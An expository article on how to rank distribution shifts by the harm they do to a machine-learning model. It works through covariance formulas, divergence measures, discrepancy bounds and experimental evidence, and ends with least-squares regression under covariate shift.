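# Ranking distribution shifts by how much they can harm a model's performance

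## What does it mean for one distribution shift to be worse than another?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later use it on. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model trained on census records from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job. The same model was 70% accurate on the West Virginia data but 61% accurate in Maryland, where the population was different.

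Other shifts barely reduce a model's performance, and some improve it. Ranking shifts from mild to severe would help people decide where they can use a model without retraining it, or which new data to buy. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, considered even the basic question of what makes a given shift likely to hurt or help a model, and by how much, to be open. Part of the difficulty is that people use "worse" for at least four different comparisons.

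### Risk, harm and two kinds of shift

Let P be the training distribution and Q the deployment distribution. Each assigns probabilities to pairs of an input X (a patient's measurements, say) and a label Y (the diagnosis). A loss function ℓ scores a single prediction. The simplest is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. A model's risk on a distribution is its expected loss there, so under the 0–1 loss risk is just the error rate. The harm that a shift does to a model f is the change in risk:

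harm = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − E_P[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here E_Q and E_P are averages over Q and P. The harm to the employment model was 0.09. Harm is negative when the model does better in deployment than in training. Risk on P means risk on fresh examples from P. A model that has memorised its training examples may do much worse on new ones from the same source, but that is overfitting and can happen without a shift.

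Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs X differs between P and Q, but the distribution of Y given X stays the same. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) gives the example of hospitals whose patients differ demographically, although the relation between symptoms and disease is the same. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) credits Shimodaira with introducing the idea in 2000.

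Conditional shift is a change in the distribution of Y given X. New measurement errors, changes in behaviour, or changes in an unrecorded factor can cause it. In the employment case, Maryland may have more of the kinds of people the model often gets wrong, which would be covariate shift. Or people with the same recorded attributes may find work at a different rate there, which would be conditional shift. Cai and colleagues treat real shifts as a combination of both.

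*Learning bounds for doubly-robust covariate shift adaptation* (2025) makes a weaker assumption than the classical definition, requiring only that the mean of Y given X stays the same. The distance between a model's prediction at each X and that mean then stays the same too, but the variance of Y around the mean can change, which would change the model's risk under squared error. The derivation below therefore uses the classical definition.

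### Harm as a covariance

Take the model's expected loss at a single input x, and write it R(x) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | X = x]. Under covariate shift the labels at x follow the same distribution before and after, so R is the same function in training and in deployment. Harm is then the difference between two averages of one function:

harm = E_Q[R(X)] − E_P[R(X)]

Now let w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) be the density ratio, which tells how many times more likely the input x is in deployment than in training. An average over Q is an average over P with weight w(x) on each input:

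E_Q[R(X)] = Σ Q(x) R(x) = Σ P(x) w(x) R(x) = E_P[w(X) R(X)]

(For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums.) *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) proves this step for a setting in which people alter their features in response to a model, and it is also the basis of most methods that correct for covariate shift. The weights themselves average to one, because Σ P(x) w(x) = Σ Q(x) = 1. Multiplying E_P[R(X)] by E_P[w(X)] therefore changes nothing, and

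harm = E_P[w(X) R(X)] − E_P[w(X)] E_P[R(X)] = Cov_P(w(X), R(X))

The right-hand side is the covariance, under the training distribution, between the density ratio and the model's expected loss. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) prove the equivalent form E_P[(w − 1) × loss] for classification error in *When to Trust a PFN*. Their w is the ratio of joint densities over inputs and labels, which reduces to w(x) under covariate shift.

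A covariate shift harms a model when the inputs that become more common tend to be those on which the model already had a high loss. If a model had the same expected loss at every input, no covariate shift would harm it. Nguyen and colleagues stress that, under the 0–1 loss, only probability that moves between the model's correct predictions and its mistakes affects accuracy.

The derivation divides by P(x), so P(x) must be positive wherever Q(x) is. An input that never occurs in training has no finite density ratio, and the training data contain no measurement of the model's loss on it. If a tenth of deployment inputs never occur in training, the training data leave the deployment error rate uncertain by up to 0.1. A conditional shift adds a separate term, E_Q[R_Q(X) − R_P(X)], where R_P and R_Q are the model's expected losses at an input under the old and new label distributions. The inputs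 alone are not enough to determine this term.

For one fixed model, then, we can order any two covariate shifts by computing and comparing the two covariances. This requires the model's expected loss at every input where the shifts differ, and those losses are specific to that model. Estimation is also hard. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* studies the general task of estimating the deployment average of an unknown bounded function, which could be a model's loss. No algorithm can do this efficiently in full generality, so an efficient algorithm must assume some regularity in the function or the distributions.

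### Two shifts and two models

Which of two shifts is worse can depend on the model. In a small example, there are three possible inputs, a, b and c, and two models, f and g, whose error rates on each input stay fixed.

| | Input a | Input b | Input c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in training (P) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability after shift 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Probability after shift 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
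| Density ratio w, shift 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| Density ratio w, shift 2 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 1 |
| Error rate of f | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Error rate of g | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Both shifts take 0.2 of the probability away from input a, which is easy for both models. Shift 1 moves it to c, and shift 2 moves it to b. In training, f has a risk of 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.135. Its risk is 0.205 after shift 1 and 0.145 after shift 2, so the harms are 0.07 and 0.01. The covariance gives the same answer. For shift 1, adding the terms for a, b and c gives 0.5 × (0.6 − 1) × 0.05 + 0 + 0.2 × (2 − 1) × 0.40 = −0.01 + 0.08 = 0.07.

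Model g's error rate is 0.165 before any shift, 0.175 after shift 1 and 0.235 after shift 2. Its harms are therefore 0.01 and 0.07, the reverse of f's. For any model, the harm of shift 1 minus the harm of shift 2 equals 0.2 times the model's error rate on c minus its error rate on b, with the subtraction done first. The order of the two shifts therefore depends only on which of these inputs the model gets wrong more often.

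Real models differ in this way. Tripuraneni and colleagues note that in character recognition, moving the character within the image typically hurts fully connected networks but has minimal effect on convolutional ones, which apply the same filters at every position. They also give an example of a shift that would affect most models in the same way, one that makes ambiguous or contradictory examples rarer.

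A shift of that last kind improves performance. In the example, suppose the probabilities in deployment are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the easy input a is more common. The risk of f falls from 0.135 to 0.095 and that of g from 0.165 to 0.125, a harm of −0.04 for both. Nguyen and colleagues observed such gains among the 14 shifts on which they tested a monitor for tabular models. Accuracy rose by 9.4 percentage points on the Adult Income dataset and by 2.3 on Diabetes Readmission. Not all 14 are pure covariate shifts, so the covariance alone may not account for these figures.

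### Four questions behind one word

Authors do not always separate the size of a shift from its difficulty. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines near shift as a slight difference between the input distributions and far shift as a larger one, but also describes the distinction as mainly reflecting how difficult the shift is. The example above gives some reason to doubt that a larger distance between distributions means more harm, since shifts 1 and 2 move equal amounts of probability. The word "difficult" is also ambiguous, because it does not specify for whom the shift is difficult.

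In most practical cases, someone has one fixed model and wants to know where it will fail, as with the employment model in Maryland. The covariance fully determines this, and shift 1 is worse for f.

A stronger claim would be that one shift is worse than another for every model in some class. It would help someone who has not yet chosen a model or cannot inspect the one in use. For the class containing only f and g, neither shift is worse than the other for both models.

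Shifts can also be compared by the most harm they could do to a model about which little is known. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (2023) gives a standard upper bound on excess risk (the risk above that of the best possible predictor) after a shift, which is the excess risk on the training distribution multiplied by the largest value of the density ratio. The same reasoning works for plain risk when the loss is never negative. Shift 1 has a largest ratio of 2, so a model with f's training risk of 0.135 can have a risk of at most 0.27 after it. Shift 2 has a largest ratio of 1.67, so the limit is 0.225.

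These limits can be reached. If a model with a training risk of 0.135 made all its errors on c, it would err there 67.5% of the time, and shift 1 would raise its risk to exactly 0.27. But f only reaches 0.205. The limits also rank shift 1 above shift 2 for every training risk, including g's, although shift 2 does g seven times as much harm. A worst-case ranking is therefore safe for setting a budget but poor for predicting what will happen to a particular model. In some cases, the argument gives no finite bound, even though an error rate can never exceed 1. For example, if training inputs follow a bell curve and deployment inputs follow one twice as wide, the density ratio grows without limit in the tails. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* criticizes much earlier work for assuming that the ratio is either bounded or exactly known, since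 both assumptions frequently fail in practice.

All three comparisons so far keep the model fixed. A learner, meaning a training procedure and whoever runs it, may instead know of the shift and adapt to it. The usual method is importance weighting, which goes back to Shimodaira's work. It weights each training example in proportion to its density ratio, so that the weighted average loss on the training data approximates the average loss in deployment. For the employment model, the learner would give more weight to West Virginians who resemble Marylanders.

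Suppose the learner can only choose between f and g. On the training distribution it picks f, which has a risk of 0.135. If it learns that shift 1 is coming, it switches to g and has a risk of 0.175 instead of the 0.205 it would have had with f. Under shift 2 it keeps f, with a risk of 0.145. The shifts therefore raise its risk by 0.04 and 0.01 respectively. Shift 1 is still worse, but switching to g avoids almost half of the 0.07 increase from keeping f. This assumes that the learner knows the error rates exactly. With finite data, the harm from a shift also includes the number of examples needed to estimate them.

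A shift can help a fixed model by giving it easier inputs. It can also help a learner that adapts to its training distribution, which may do better on the deployment distribution because it trained on a different one. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) reviews earlier results in which certain fixed learning methods gained from such a mismatch, but notes that they might have gained only because they were suboptimal. It then shows that, even when an efficient learner can adapt optimally to its training distribution, a class of functions can be learnable under some training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same. So Q = P is a natural zero point for measuring harm to a fixed model, but it need not be the best case for a learner that adapts.

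Harm as defined here is also easy to confuse with the change in risk caused by retraining. For example, after a hospital system updates a model on data from a new site, the new model may work less well for patients at the old site. *TRACE* (2026) analyses this change, which is the new model's risk minus the old model's risk, both on the original distribution. Harm as defined here instead keeps the model fixed and changes the distribution.

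### Total and partial orders

A ranking is a total order if it ranks every pair, and a partial order if it may leave some pairs unranked. Two shifts that a given partial order does not rank are incomparable under it. In both cases the ranking has to be transitive: if shift 1 is at least as bad as shift 2, and shift 2 at least as bad as shift 3, then shift 1 is at least as bad as shift 3. (Two different shifts can do equal harm, so a strict mathematician would say "preorder", which permits ties.)

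Harm to a single model is a number, so f alone gives a total order of shifts, and g alone gives another. To rank shifts for both models at once, we can call one shift worse than another only if it does more harm to both. The helpful shift with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 then ranks below shifts 1 and 2. Shifts 1 and 2 are incomparable, because one does more harm to f and the other does more harm to g. Measuring f or g further couldn't change this, since we already know everything about them.

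In probability theory, such rankings are called integral stochastic orders. One random quantity ranks at or below another if the expected value of every function in a chosen class, called the generator of the order, is no larger under the first than under the second (*Applications of Stochastic Ordering to Wireless Communications*, 2011; *Inequalities and bounds for expected order statistics from transform-ordered families*, 2024). For distribution shifts, these functions are the expected losses R(x) of the models under consideration. Each model's training risk is the same for both shifts being compared, so it cancels, and ranking shifts by harm gives the same order as ranking them by deployment risk.

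Each model added to the class adds a condition that a comparison must satisfy, so a larger class can only remove comparisons. Suppose we add a third model h with error rates of 0.40, 0.05 and 0.05. Because h does badly on input a, the shift that helped f and g raises h's risk by 0.07, while shifts 1 and 2 each lower it by 0.07. Adding h therefore removes the comparisons on which f and g agreed.

If the class contains every possible pattern of error rates, any two distinct shifts are incomparable, meaning that neither is worse for every model. When shifts P and Q differ, P puts more probability on some input x and Q puts more on some other input y, because the probabilities under each shift sum to one. A model that errs only on x does worse under P, while a model that errs only on y does worse under Q.

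Restricting the class of models can give a useful order. Suppose every model in the class has an error rate that never falls from a to b to c, perhaps because the inputs are photographs taken in fading light. This class includes f but not g. Shift 1 is now at least as harmful as shift 2 for every model in the class, because each model does at least as badly on c as on b. We can know this without measuring any error rates. The order is still partial. A shift to probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 harms f less than shift 1 does, but it does more harm than shift 1 to another model in the class, with error rates of 0, 0.40 and 0.40. Tripuraneni and colleagues restrict both the models and the data, and define when one covariate shift is harder than another for regression on inputs from a bell-shaped distribution.

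## Does a larger distance from the training data mean more harm?

We can compare shifts without looking at any model by measuring how far each deployment distribution is from the training distribution. This usually requires only inputs, which are cheaper to collect than labels. The distance limits how much harm a covariate shift can do, but two shifts at the same distance can do very different amounts of harm, and one may even improve the model's performance.

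### Four distances

Here P and Q are distributions of inputs alone, and w(x) is again the density ratio. Four measures are common:

- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, TV = ½ Σ |Q(x) − P(x)|. It equals the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn P into Q.
- KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio over deployment inputs, KL = E_Q[log w(X)]. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.
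- Chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio over training inputs, χ² = E_P[(w(X) − 1)²].
- Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to travel to turn P into Q. It requires a measure of how far apart two inputs are.

The table gives all four for the shifts in the earlier example, with the inputs a, b and c one unit apart on a line. Shift 3 is helpful because it made the easy input, a, more common.

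| | Shift 1 | Shift 2 | Shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of a, b, c | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Total variation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0.124 | 0.102 | 0.085 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Harm to f | 0.07 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Harm to g | 0.01 | 0.07 | −0.04 |

All three shifts have the same total variation, although one helps both models. KL and chi-squared divergence happen to rank the shifts by their harm to f, but this order is wrong for g. The helpful shift has a larger Wasserstein distance from the training data than shift 2, which harms both models. Wasserstein distances also depend on how we place the inputs. If c lay between a and b, the distance would be 0.2 for shift 1 and 0.4 for shift 2.

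### Total variation limits harm but does not rank it

Suppose the loss always lies between 0 and some number B. As before, R(x) is the model's expected loss at input x, so

harm = Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] R(x)

The differences Q(x) − P(x) add up to zero because both distributions sum to one, so the positive differences total TV and the negative ones total −TV. Harm is largest when R equals B wherever Q is larger than P and 0 everywhere else, which gives B × TV. Swapping these two values gives the smallest possible harm, −B × TV. The same proof covers conditional shift if P and Q are distributions over both inputs and labels, but measuring that distance requires deployment labels.

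For classification error, B is 1 and the limit is TV. Nguyen and colleagues prove a limit of 2 × TV, which is twice as high as necessary because their proof adds the gains and losses of probability together. They state that for a shift to reach their limit, the density ratio must differ from 1 only where the model errs, and always in the same direction. Because the ratio averages 1, this is possible only when there is no shift. Real shifts can reach the lower limit of TV. For example, if a model is always wrong on c and always right on a and b, shift 1 raises its error rate from 0.2 to 0.4.

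The limit is the same whether a shift moves probability into or out of the region where the model errs. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this with one classifier and two shifts of equal total variation. One shift moves inputs into the classifier's mistake region and lowers its accuracy, while the other moves them out and preserves or improves it. A very large shift can also be harmless. In one of their synthetic tests, they move the inputs of a two-class problem parallel to the boundary between the classes, by up to 7.1 standard deviations. If the inputs follow a bell curve in that direction, the old and new distributions hardly overlap at the largest shift, and total variation is above 0.99. The shift is still benign because no input moves closer to the boundary.

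For an accurate model, the limit that total variation gives on the error rate also tends to be needlessly high. If the error rate in training is 0.01, this limit is 0.21 after shift 1, while the earlier limit based on the largest density ratio is 0.02.

### Why other divergences have the same problem

Total variation, KL divergence and chi-squared divergence are f-divergences (this f is unrelated to the model f). Each is an average E_P[φ(w(X))], where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The function φ(w) is ½|w − 1| for total variation, w log w for KL divergence and (w − 1)² for chi-squared divergence.

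An f-divergence depends only on how much of the training distribution has each density ratio, not on which inputs have it. Suppose an easy kind of input and a hard kind each make up a tenth of the training data. One shift doubles the share of the easy kind and shrinks everything else in proportion, and a second shift does the same for the hard kind. In both cases, a tenth of the training distribution has a density ratio of 2 and the rest has a ratio of 8/9. Any f-divergence therefore has the same value for both shifts, although the first probably helps the model's performance and the second probably harms it.

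We can separate what chi-squared divergence measures from what it misses. Harm is the covariance of w and R, and a covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. The standard deviation of w is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so

harm = (correlation of w and R) × √χ² × (standard deviation of R)

For f, the standard deviation of R is 0.134. The correlation is 0.99 under shift 1, 0.16 under shift 2 and −0.74 under shift 3. These correlations account for most of the difference in harm between the shifts, since √χ² only ranges from 0.40 to 0.53. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the formula also limits harm to at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the model's expected loss. This limit is low for a model that does about equally well on all inputs.

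### The most harm a shift could do

Distances are better suited to ranking shifts by the most harm they could do. Suppose we know how a model's expected losses are spread over the training distribution, but not which inputs have which losses. For a model like f, we would know that the error rate is 0.40 on 20% of training inputs, 0.10 on 30%, and 0.05 on the remaining 50%. We can then use a simple argument to find the most harm each shift could do. To make the argument exact, let a, b and c now be regions that each contain many inputs, where the density ratio is constant within a region but the losses may vary.

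The training risk is fixed, so harm is largest when E_P[w(X) R(X)] is largest. If two small pieces of the input space have equal training probability, and piece 1 has the higher density ratio but the lower loss, then exchanging their losses raises this expectation in proportion to (w₁ − w₂)(R₂ − R₁), which is positive. The expectation is therefore largest when the largest losses fall on the largest density ratios, and so on down the order, which is the Hardy–Littlewood rearrangement inequality.

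Under shift 1, the density ratios are 2 on c, 1 on b and 0.6 on a. The losses of f are also highest on c and lowest on a, so rearranging them can't raise the harm above f's 0.07. Under shift 2, b has the largest ratio and contains 30% of training inputs. The worst arrangement puts the error rate of 0.40 on two thirds of b and the error rate of 0.10 on the rest of b and all of c. This gives a risk of 0.185 and a harm of 0.05, while the harm for f is 0.01.

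We can also compare two shifts for every possible spread of losses. Suppose we sort the inputs by density ratio, from largest to smallest, and collect them until their total training probability is t. Let W(t) be their total probability in deployment. No other set of inputs with training probability t has a higher deployment probability, so W(t) is the highest possible deployment error rate for a classifier with a training error rate of t.

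| Training error rate t | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest error rate after shift 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Highest error rate after shift 2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Highest error rate after shift 3 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The curve for shift 1 is never below the curve for shift 2, so shift 1 is at least as dangerous for every spread of losses. We can show this by splitting any spread into layers. The spread of f consists of a loss of 0.05 on all inputs, another 0.05 on half of them, and another 0.30 on a fifth. In the worst arrangement, each layer covers the inputs with the highest density ratios, so a layer of height h on a fraction t of inputs adds h × W(t) to the risk. For shift 1, the total is 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.205, as before. Each layer adds at least as much under shift 1 as under shift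 2, because W(t) is at least as high for every t. If the curve for shift 1 were lower at some t, shift 1 would be less dangerous for a model that is always wrong on a fraction t of inputs and always right on the rest.

Total variation is the largest gap between W(t) and t. The gap reaches 0.2 under both shifts, at t = 0.2 for shift 1 and at t = 0.3 for shift 2. Total variation therefore doesn't reflect the difference between the shifts, which matters only for fairly accurate models.

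Comparing the curves gives the same result as comparing the density ratios by the convex order, in which one ratio is at least as large as another if E_P[φ(w)] is at least as large for every convex function φ. For any number k, the largest value of W(t) − kt equals E_P[max(w − k, 0)], because the best set to collect contains exactly the inputs with a density ratio above k. A higher curve therefore gives a higher average of max(w − k, 0) for every k. Any convex function is a combination of these functions and a straight line, and the straight line makes no difference because both density ratios average 1. The converse holds because W is concave, so these largest values determine it completely.

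Every f-divergence therefore ranks shift 1 at or above shift 2, as the figures for KL and chi-squared divergence illustrate. More generally, all f-divergences agree on how to rank two shifts exactly when one shift is at least as dangerous as the other, in the worst case, for every spread of losses. If KL and chi-squared divergence rank two shifts in opposite orders, neither shift is the more dangerous one for every spread.

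This order is also partial. The curve for shift 3 is below the other two when t is under 0.5 and above them when t is between 0.5 and 1. Shift 3 is therefore incomparable with shifts 1 and 2, even though KL and chi-squared divergence both rank it last. An f-divergence with φ(w) = max(0.6 − w, 0) ranks it first, with a value of 0.02 against 0 for the others. Few people deploy a classifier that is wrong more than half the time, so this reversal matters little in practice for classification error.

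A shift that ranks higher in this order does not necessarily do more harm to a known model such as g, and the same is true of the limits from the largest density ratio. Under either shift, the harm is at most 0.07 for losses with the same spread as g's. The harm to g reaches 0.07 under shift 2, because g's losses are arranged in the worst way for that shift. It is only 0.01 under shift 1, where their arrangement is not the worst.

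### Counting only the differences that models can detect

The worst arrangement of losses may belong to a model that no training procedure would produce. Discrepancy distances reduce this problem by considering only a chosen class of models. For classifiers, the discrepancy D is found by taking the region of inputs on which two models in the class disagree, and finding the largest difference, over all such pairs, between the probabilities that P and Q give to that region. Total variation is the largest difference over all regions, so D never exceeds it. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) traces this approach to work by Ben-David and colleagues in 2006 and 2010.

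Disagreements matter because they let us bound harm without knowing where a model errs. Let h be the model in use and h* any other model in the class. When h makes a mistake, either h* makes one too or the two models disagree. When they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Hence

risk_Q(h) ≤ Q(h ≠ h*) + risk_Q(h*)
≤ P(h ≠ h*) + D + risk_Q(h*)
≤ risk_P(h) + risk_P(h*) + D + risk_Q(h*)

The harm to h is therefore at most D plus the sum of the risks of h* on the two distributions. We can choose the h* that minimizes this sum, and the minimum is the joint error of the class.

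Suppose every model in the class classifies images by brightness alone. A shift to completely different shapes with the same distribution of brightness has a discrepancy of zero, even if its total variation is 1. The shift can still harm these models if the correct label depends on shape, and a ranking by discrepancy alone can miss this harm. The joint error accounts for it, but measuring the joint error requires deployment labels.

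Discrepancy also does not distinguish an increase in probability from a decrease. In the running example, suppose the models in a class always agree on a and b and can disagree only on c. Shifts 1, 2 and 3 then have discrepancies of 0.2, 0 and 0.1. Shift 3 has a larger discrepancy than shift 2, but it makes c rarer and so lowers the error rate of a model that errs only on c. Shift 2 leaves that model's error rate unchanged.

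Chen and Xia discuss a later bound, by Zhao and colleagues in 2019, that replaces the joint error with the average difference between the correct labels in training and in deployment. This difference is zero under covariate shift, so only a discrepancy remains. Chen and Xia state the bound for any class of models, but it also needs the class to contain the correct labelling rule. Without that condition, the class could consist of a single model. Its discrepancy would be zero because it has no two models that disagree, and the bound would wrongly imply that no covariate shift can harm the model.

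Chen and Xia's main objection is that nobody can estimate the difference between the old and new labels for deployment inputs that never occur in training. They instead use a form of the Wasserstein distance with an added entropy term, which ensures a single best plan for moving probability. The plan pairs training inputs mostly with nearby deployment inputs, and they compare the label distributions within each pair. This works even when the two sets of inputs do not overlap, but it can register a change in labels under pure covariate shift, because two nearby inputs may have different label distributions.

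The Wasserstein distance limits harm if nearby inputs have similar losses. Suppose R changes by at most L per unit of distance. Moving probability then changes the risk by at most L times the amount moved times the distance, so harm is at most L times the Wasserstein distance. The steepest change for f is 0.30, between b and c, which gives limits of 0.12 for shift 1 and 0.06 for shift 2. Chen and Xia similarly assume that the model and the loss change only gradually. The 0–1 loss of a classifier usually violates this assumption, since it can jump from 0 to 1 at the boundary between two classes.

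In *Beyond Discrepancy*, Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri (2026) make the broader objection that bounds based on discrepancy rarely guarantee high accuracy in deployment. They assume instead that some unknown projection of the features unifies the training and deployment distributions, an idea from Invariant Risk Minimization, a training method that looks for features whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. Under this assumption, they show that a learner can reach high accuracy with far fewer deployment samples. Their bounds cover linear maps and neural networks, and use a new measure of complexity called the distance dimension. For a learner that can adapt, the difficulty of a shift then depends on both how far apart the two distributions are and how they are related.

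### How well distances predict harm in experiments

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory et al., 2021) tested whether several established distances could estimate the change in an image classifier's accuracy under natural and synthetic shifts. The Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of image features, was not reliable, and neither was maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of many functions of the inputs. The change in the classifier's average confidence gave better estimates.

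More recent results on tabular data support the same conclusion. Nguyen and colleagues also ran several existing shift detectors on their 14 shifts, in batches of 128 inputs. They classed seven of the shifts as harmful, with accuracy drops of more than 4.8 percentage points, and seven as benign. They set each detector to raise an alarm on about 5% of batches when there was no shift. A detector based on maximum mean discrepancy raised an alarm on practically every batch for five of the seven benign shifts, including Adult Income, where accuracy rose. It also detected most of the harmful shifts, at rates between 68% and 100%. These results show that a detectable shift need not be harmful. They are weaker evidence on whether larger distances go with larger accuracy drops, because an alarm does not measure how large the distance was.

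To compare a shift's size with its harm directly, we would need to know the true distributions. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, came close to this with synthetic images. They trained normalizing flows, which are generative models that give exact probability densities, on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals. They trained a classifier on 5,000 generated images at a time and tested it on a fixed set of 2,000 unaltered ones. In some runs they made the training classes unequal in size, and in others they added random noise to the training images.

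| Change to the training images | KL divergence of class frequencies (nats) | Test accuracy (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 | 97.67 | 0 |
| Classes 50/30/20 | 0.070 | 97.45 | −0.22 |
| Classes 70/20/10 | 0.293 | 97.38 | −0.28 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.10 | 0.0001 | 95.70 | −1.97 |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.15 | 0.0001 | 76.92 | −20.75 |

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that the type of shift matters far more than its size. They report that KL divergence explains only about 4% of the variation in accuracy drops, and they describe the strongest noise as comparable in KL divergence to class imbalance. But they computed the divergence from class frequencies alone, which noise does not change. Measured over whole images, the noise is almost certainly a much larger shift than the class imbalance, because each image has nearly 200,000 pixel values and independent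 noise on all of them makes noisy images easy to tell from clean ones. The experiment therefore does not compare shifts of equal size. The largest accuracy drop is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 13 points over only three runs.

The small effect of class imbalance has a simpler explanation. In the most unequal training set, the rarest class made up 10% of images, compared with a third of the test set, so the largest density ratio was 3.3. The classifier's error rate on held-out images with the same unequal classes was 1.2%, so changing the class frequencies could raise it to at most 4%. The bound from total variation, which was 0.37, is much looser and allows a rise of 37 points. Both types of change altered the training data and left the test data alone, so the table compares differently trained classifiers on one test set and doesn't measure the harm to a fixed model. For the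 strongest noise, the harm to a fixed model is similar to the change in the table, since the classifier was 98.03% accurate on held-out noisy images and 76.92% accurate on clean ones.

The strongest result in favour of distances comes from *TABMF* (Kamel, Atienza and colleagues, 2026), which adapted two pretrained tabular models to turn a whole labelled dataset into a single vector. The training used only synthetic datasets, and brought the vectors of two altered samples of the same dataset closer together while pushing those of different datasets apart. For nine tasks from TableShift, a benchmark of real shifts in tabular data, Kamel and colleagues then measured the distance between the vectors for data from before and after the shift. They compared these distances with the published accuracy drop for each task, averaged over many models.

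The rank correlation was 0.933 for one of their encoders and 0.917 for the other. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical, and swapping four separate pairs of neighbouring tasks would lower it to 0.933. Existing ways of representing a dataset as a vector gave correlations from −0.15 to 0.85. All of these figures are imprecise because there were only nine tasks. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 0.99 for the correlation of 0.933, and Kamel and colleagues do not claim that any encoder is better than another.

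The choice of tasks also made the problem easier. Accuracy fell in all nine, by 1.9 to 35.2 percentage points, so there were no helpful shifts that a distance could rank too high. Each shift came from a different task, so the result does not show how well the distance would order several shifts of one task. Averaging over models removes the kind of disagreement seen between f and g. The encoders take labels as well as inputs, so they can respond to conditional shift but need labelled data from deployment. Anyone with such data can measure a particular model's accuracy drop directly.

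## When is one covariate shift harder than another for linear regression?

The distances in the previous section don't account for where a model tends to err. For least-squares linear regression, we can determine this without examining a particular trained model, because the method makes its largest errors along directions in which the training inputs hardly vary. Tripuraneni and colleagues use an exact formula for the method's average error after a covariate shift to motivate a condition for one shift to be harder than another.

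### Variance along a direction

Suppose each input is a pair of exam marks, one in maths and one in physics, each measured as a difference from its average. Each mark has a variance of 1.25, and their covariance is 0.75. The covariance matrix has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, so its rows are (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25).

Because the covariance is positive, students who do well in one subject tend to do well in the other, and the plotted marks form a long, narrow cloud. Along the length of the cloud, where both marks rise together, the variance is 1.25 + 0.75 = 2. Across it, where one mark rises as the other falls, the variance is 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5. These two perpendicular directions are the eigendirections of the covariance matrix, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. Inputs with n features have n eigendirections, and an input's components along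 different eigendirections are uncorrelated.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the training inputs, with eigendirections vᵢ (each of length one) and eigenvalues λᵢ, and let Σ* be the covariance matrix of the deployment inputs. The overlap coefficient rᵢ is the variance of the deployment inputs along the i-th training eigendirection:

rᵢ = vᵢᵀ Σ* vᵢ

Without a shift, rᵢ equals λᵢ. At a second school, the marks might have the same variances but no correlation, so r is 1.25 in both directions. At a third, the covariance might be −0.75, so r is 0.5 along the old cloud and 2 across it. We would miss both shifts if we compared the marks one subject at a time, because each subject still has a variance of 1.25. The total variance, which is the sum of the overlap coefficients, also stays at 2.5.

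### The error of least squares after a shift

Suppose each label is a linear function of n features plus random noise with variance σ². The learner fits the coefficients by least squares on m training examples, where m > n + 1. The inputs follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ in training and Σ* in deployment. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free label, averaged over deployment inputs and possible training sets. The risk is this error plus σ². Since σ² is the same before and after the shift, the harm equals the change in error.

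Tripuraneni and colleagues give the formula

error = σ² × n/(m − n − 1) × (1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ/λᵢ

To derive the formula, let b be the true coefficients, b̂ the learner's estimate, ε the noise in the training labels, and X the matrix of training inputs with one example per column. Least squares gives b̂ − b = (XXᵀ)⁻¹Xε. For fixed inputs, this estimation error has covariance matrix σ²(XXᵀ)⁻¹. The average of (XXᵀ)⁻¹ over Gaussian training inputs is Σ⁻¹/(m − n − 1), a standard result that requires m > n + 1. The estimated coefficient along eigendirection i then has variance σ²/((m − n − 1)λᵢ), and the errors along different eigendirections are uncorrelated. A deployment input multiplies each coefficient's error by its component in that direction, so direction i contributes rᵢ times the coefficient's variance to the expected squared prediction error. Summing over i gives the formula.

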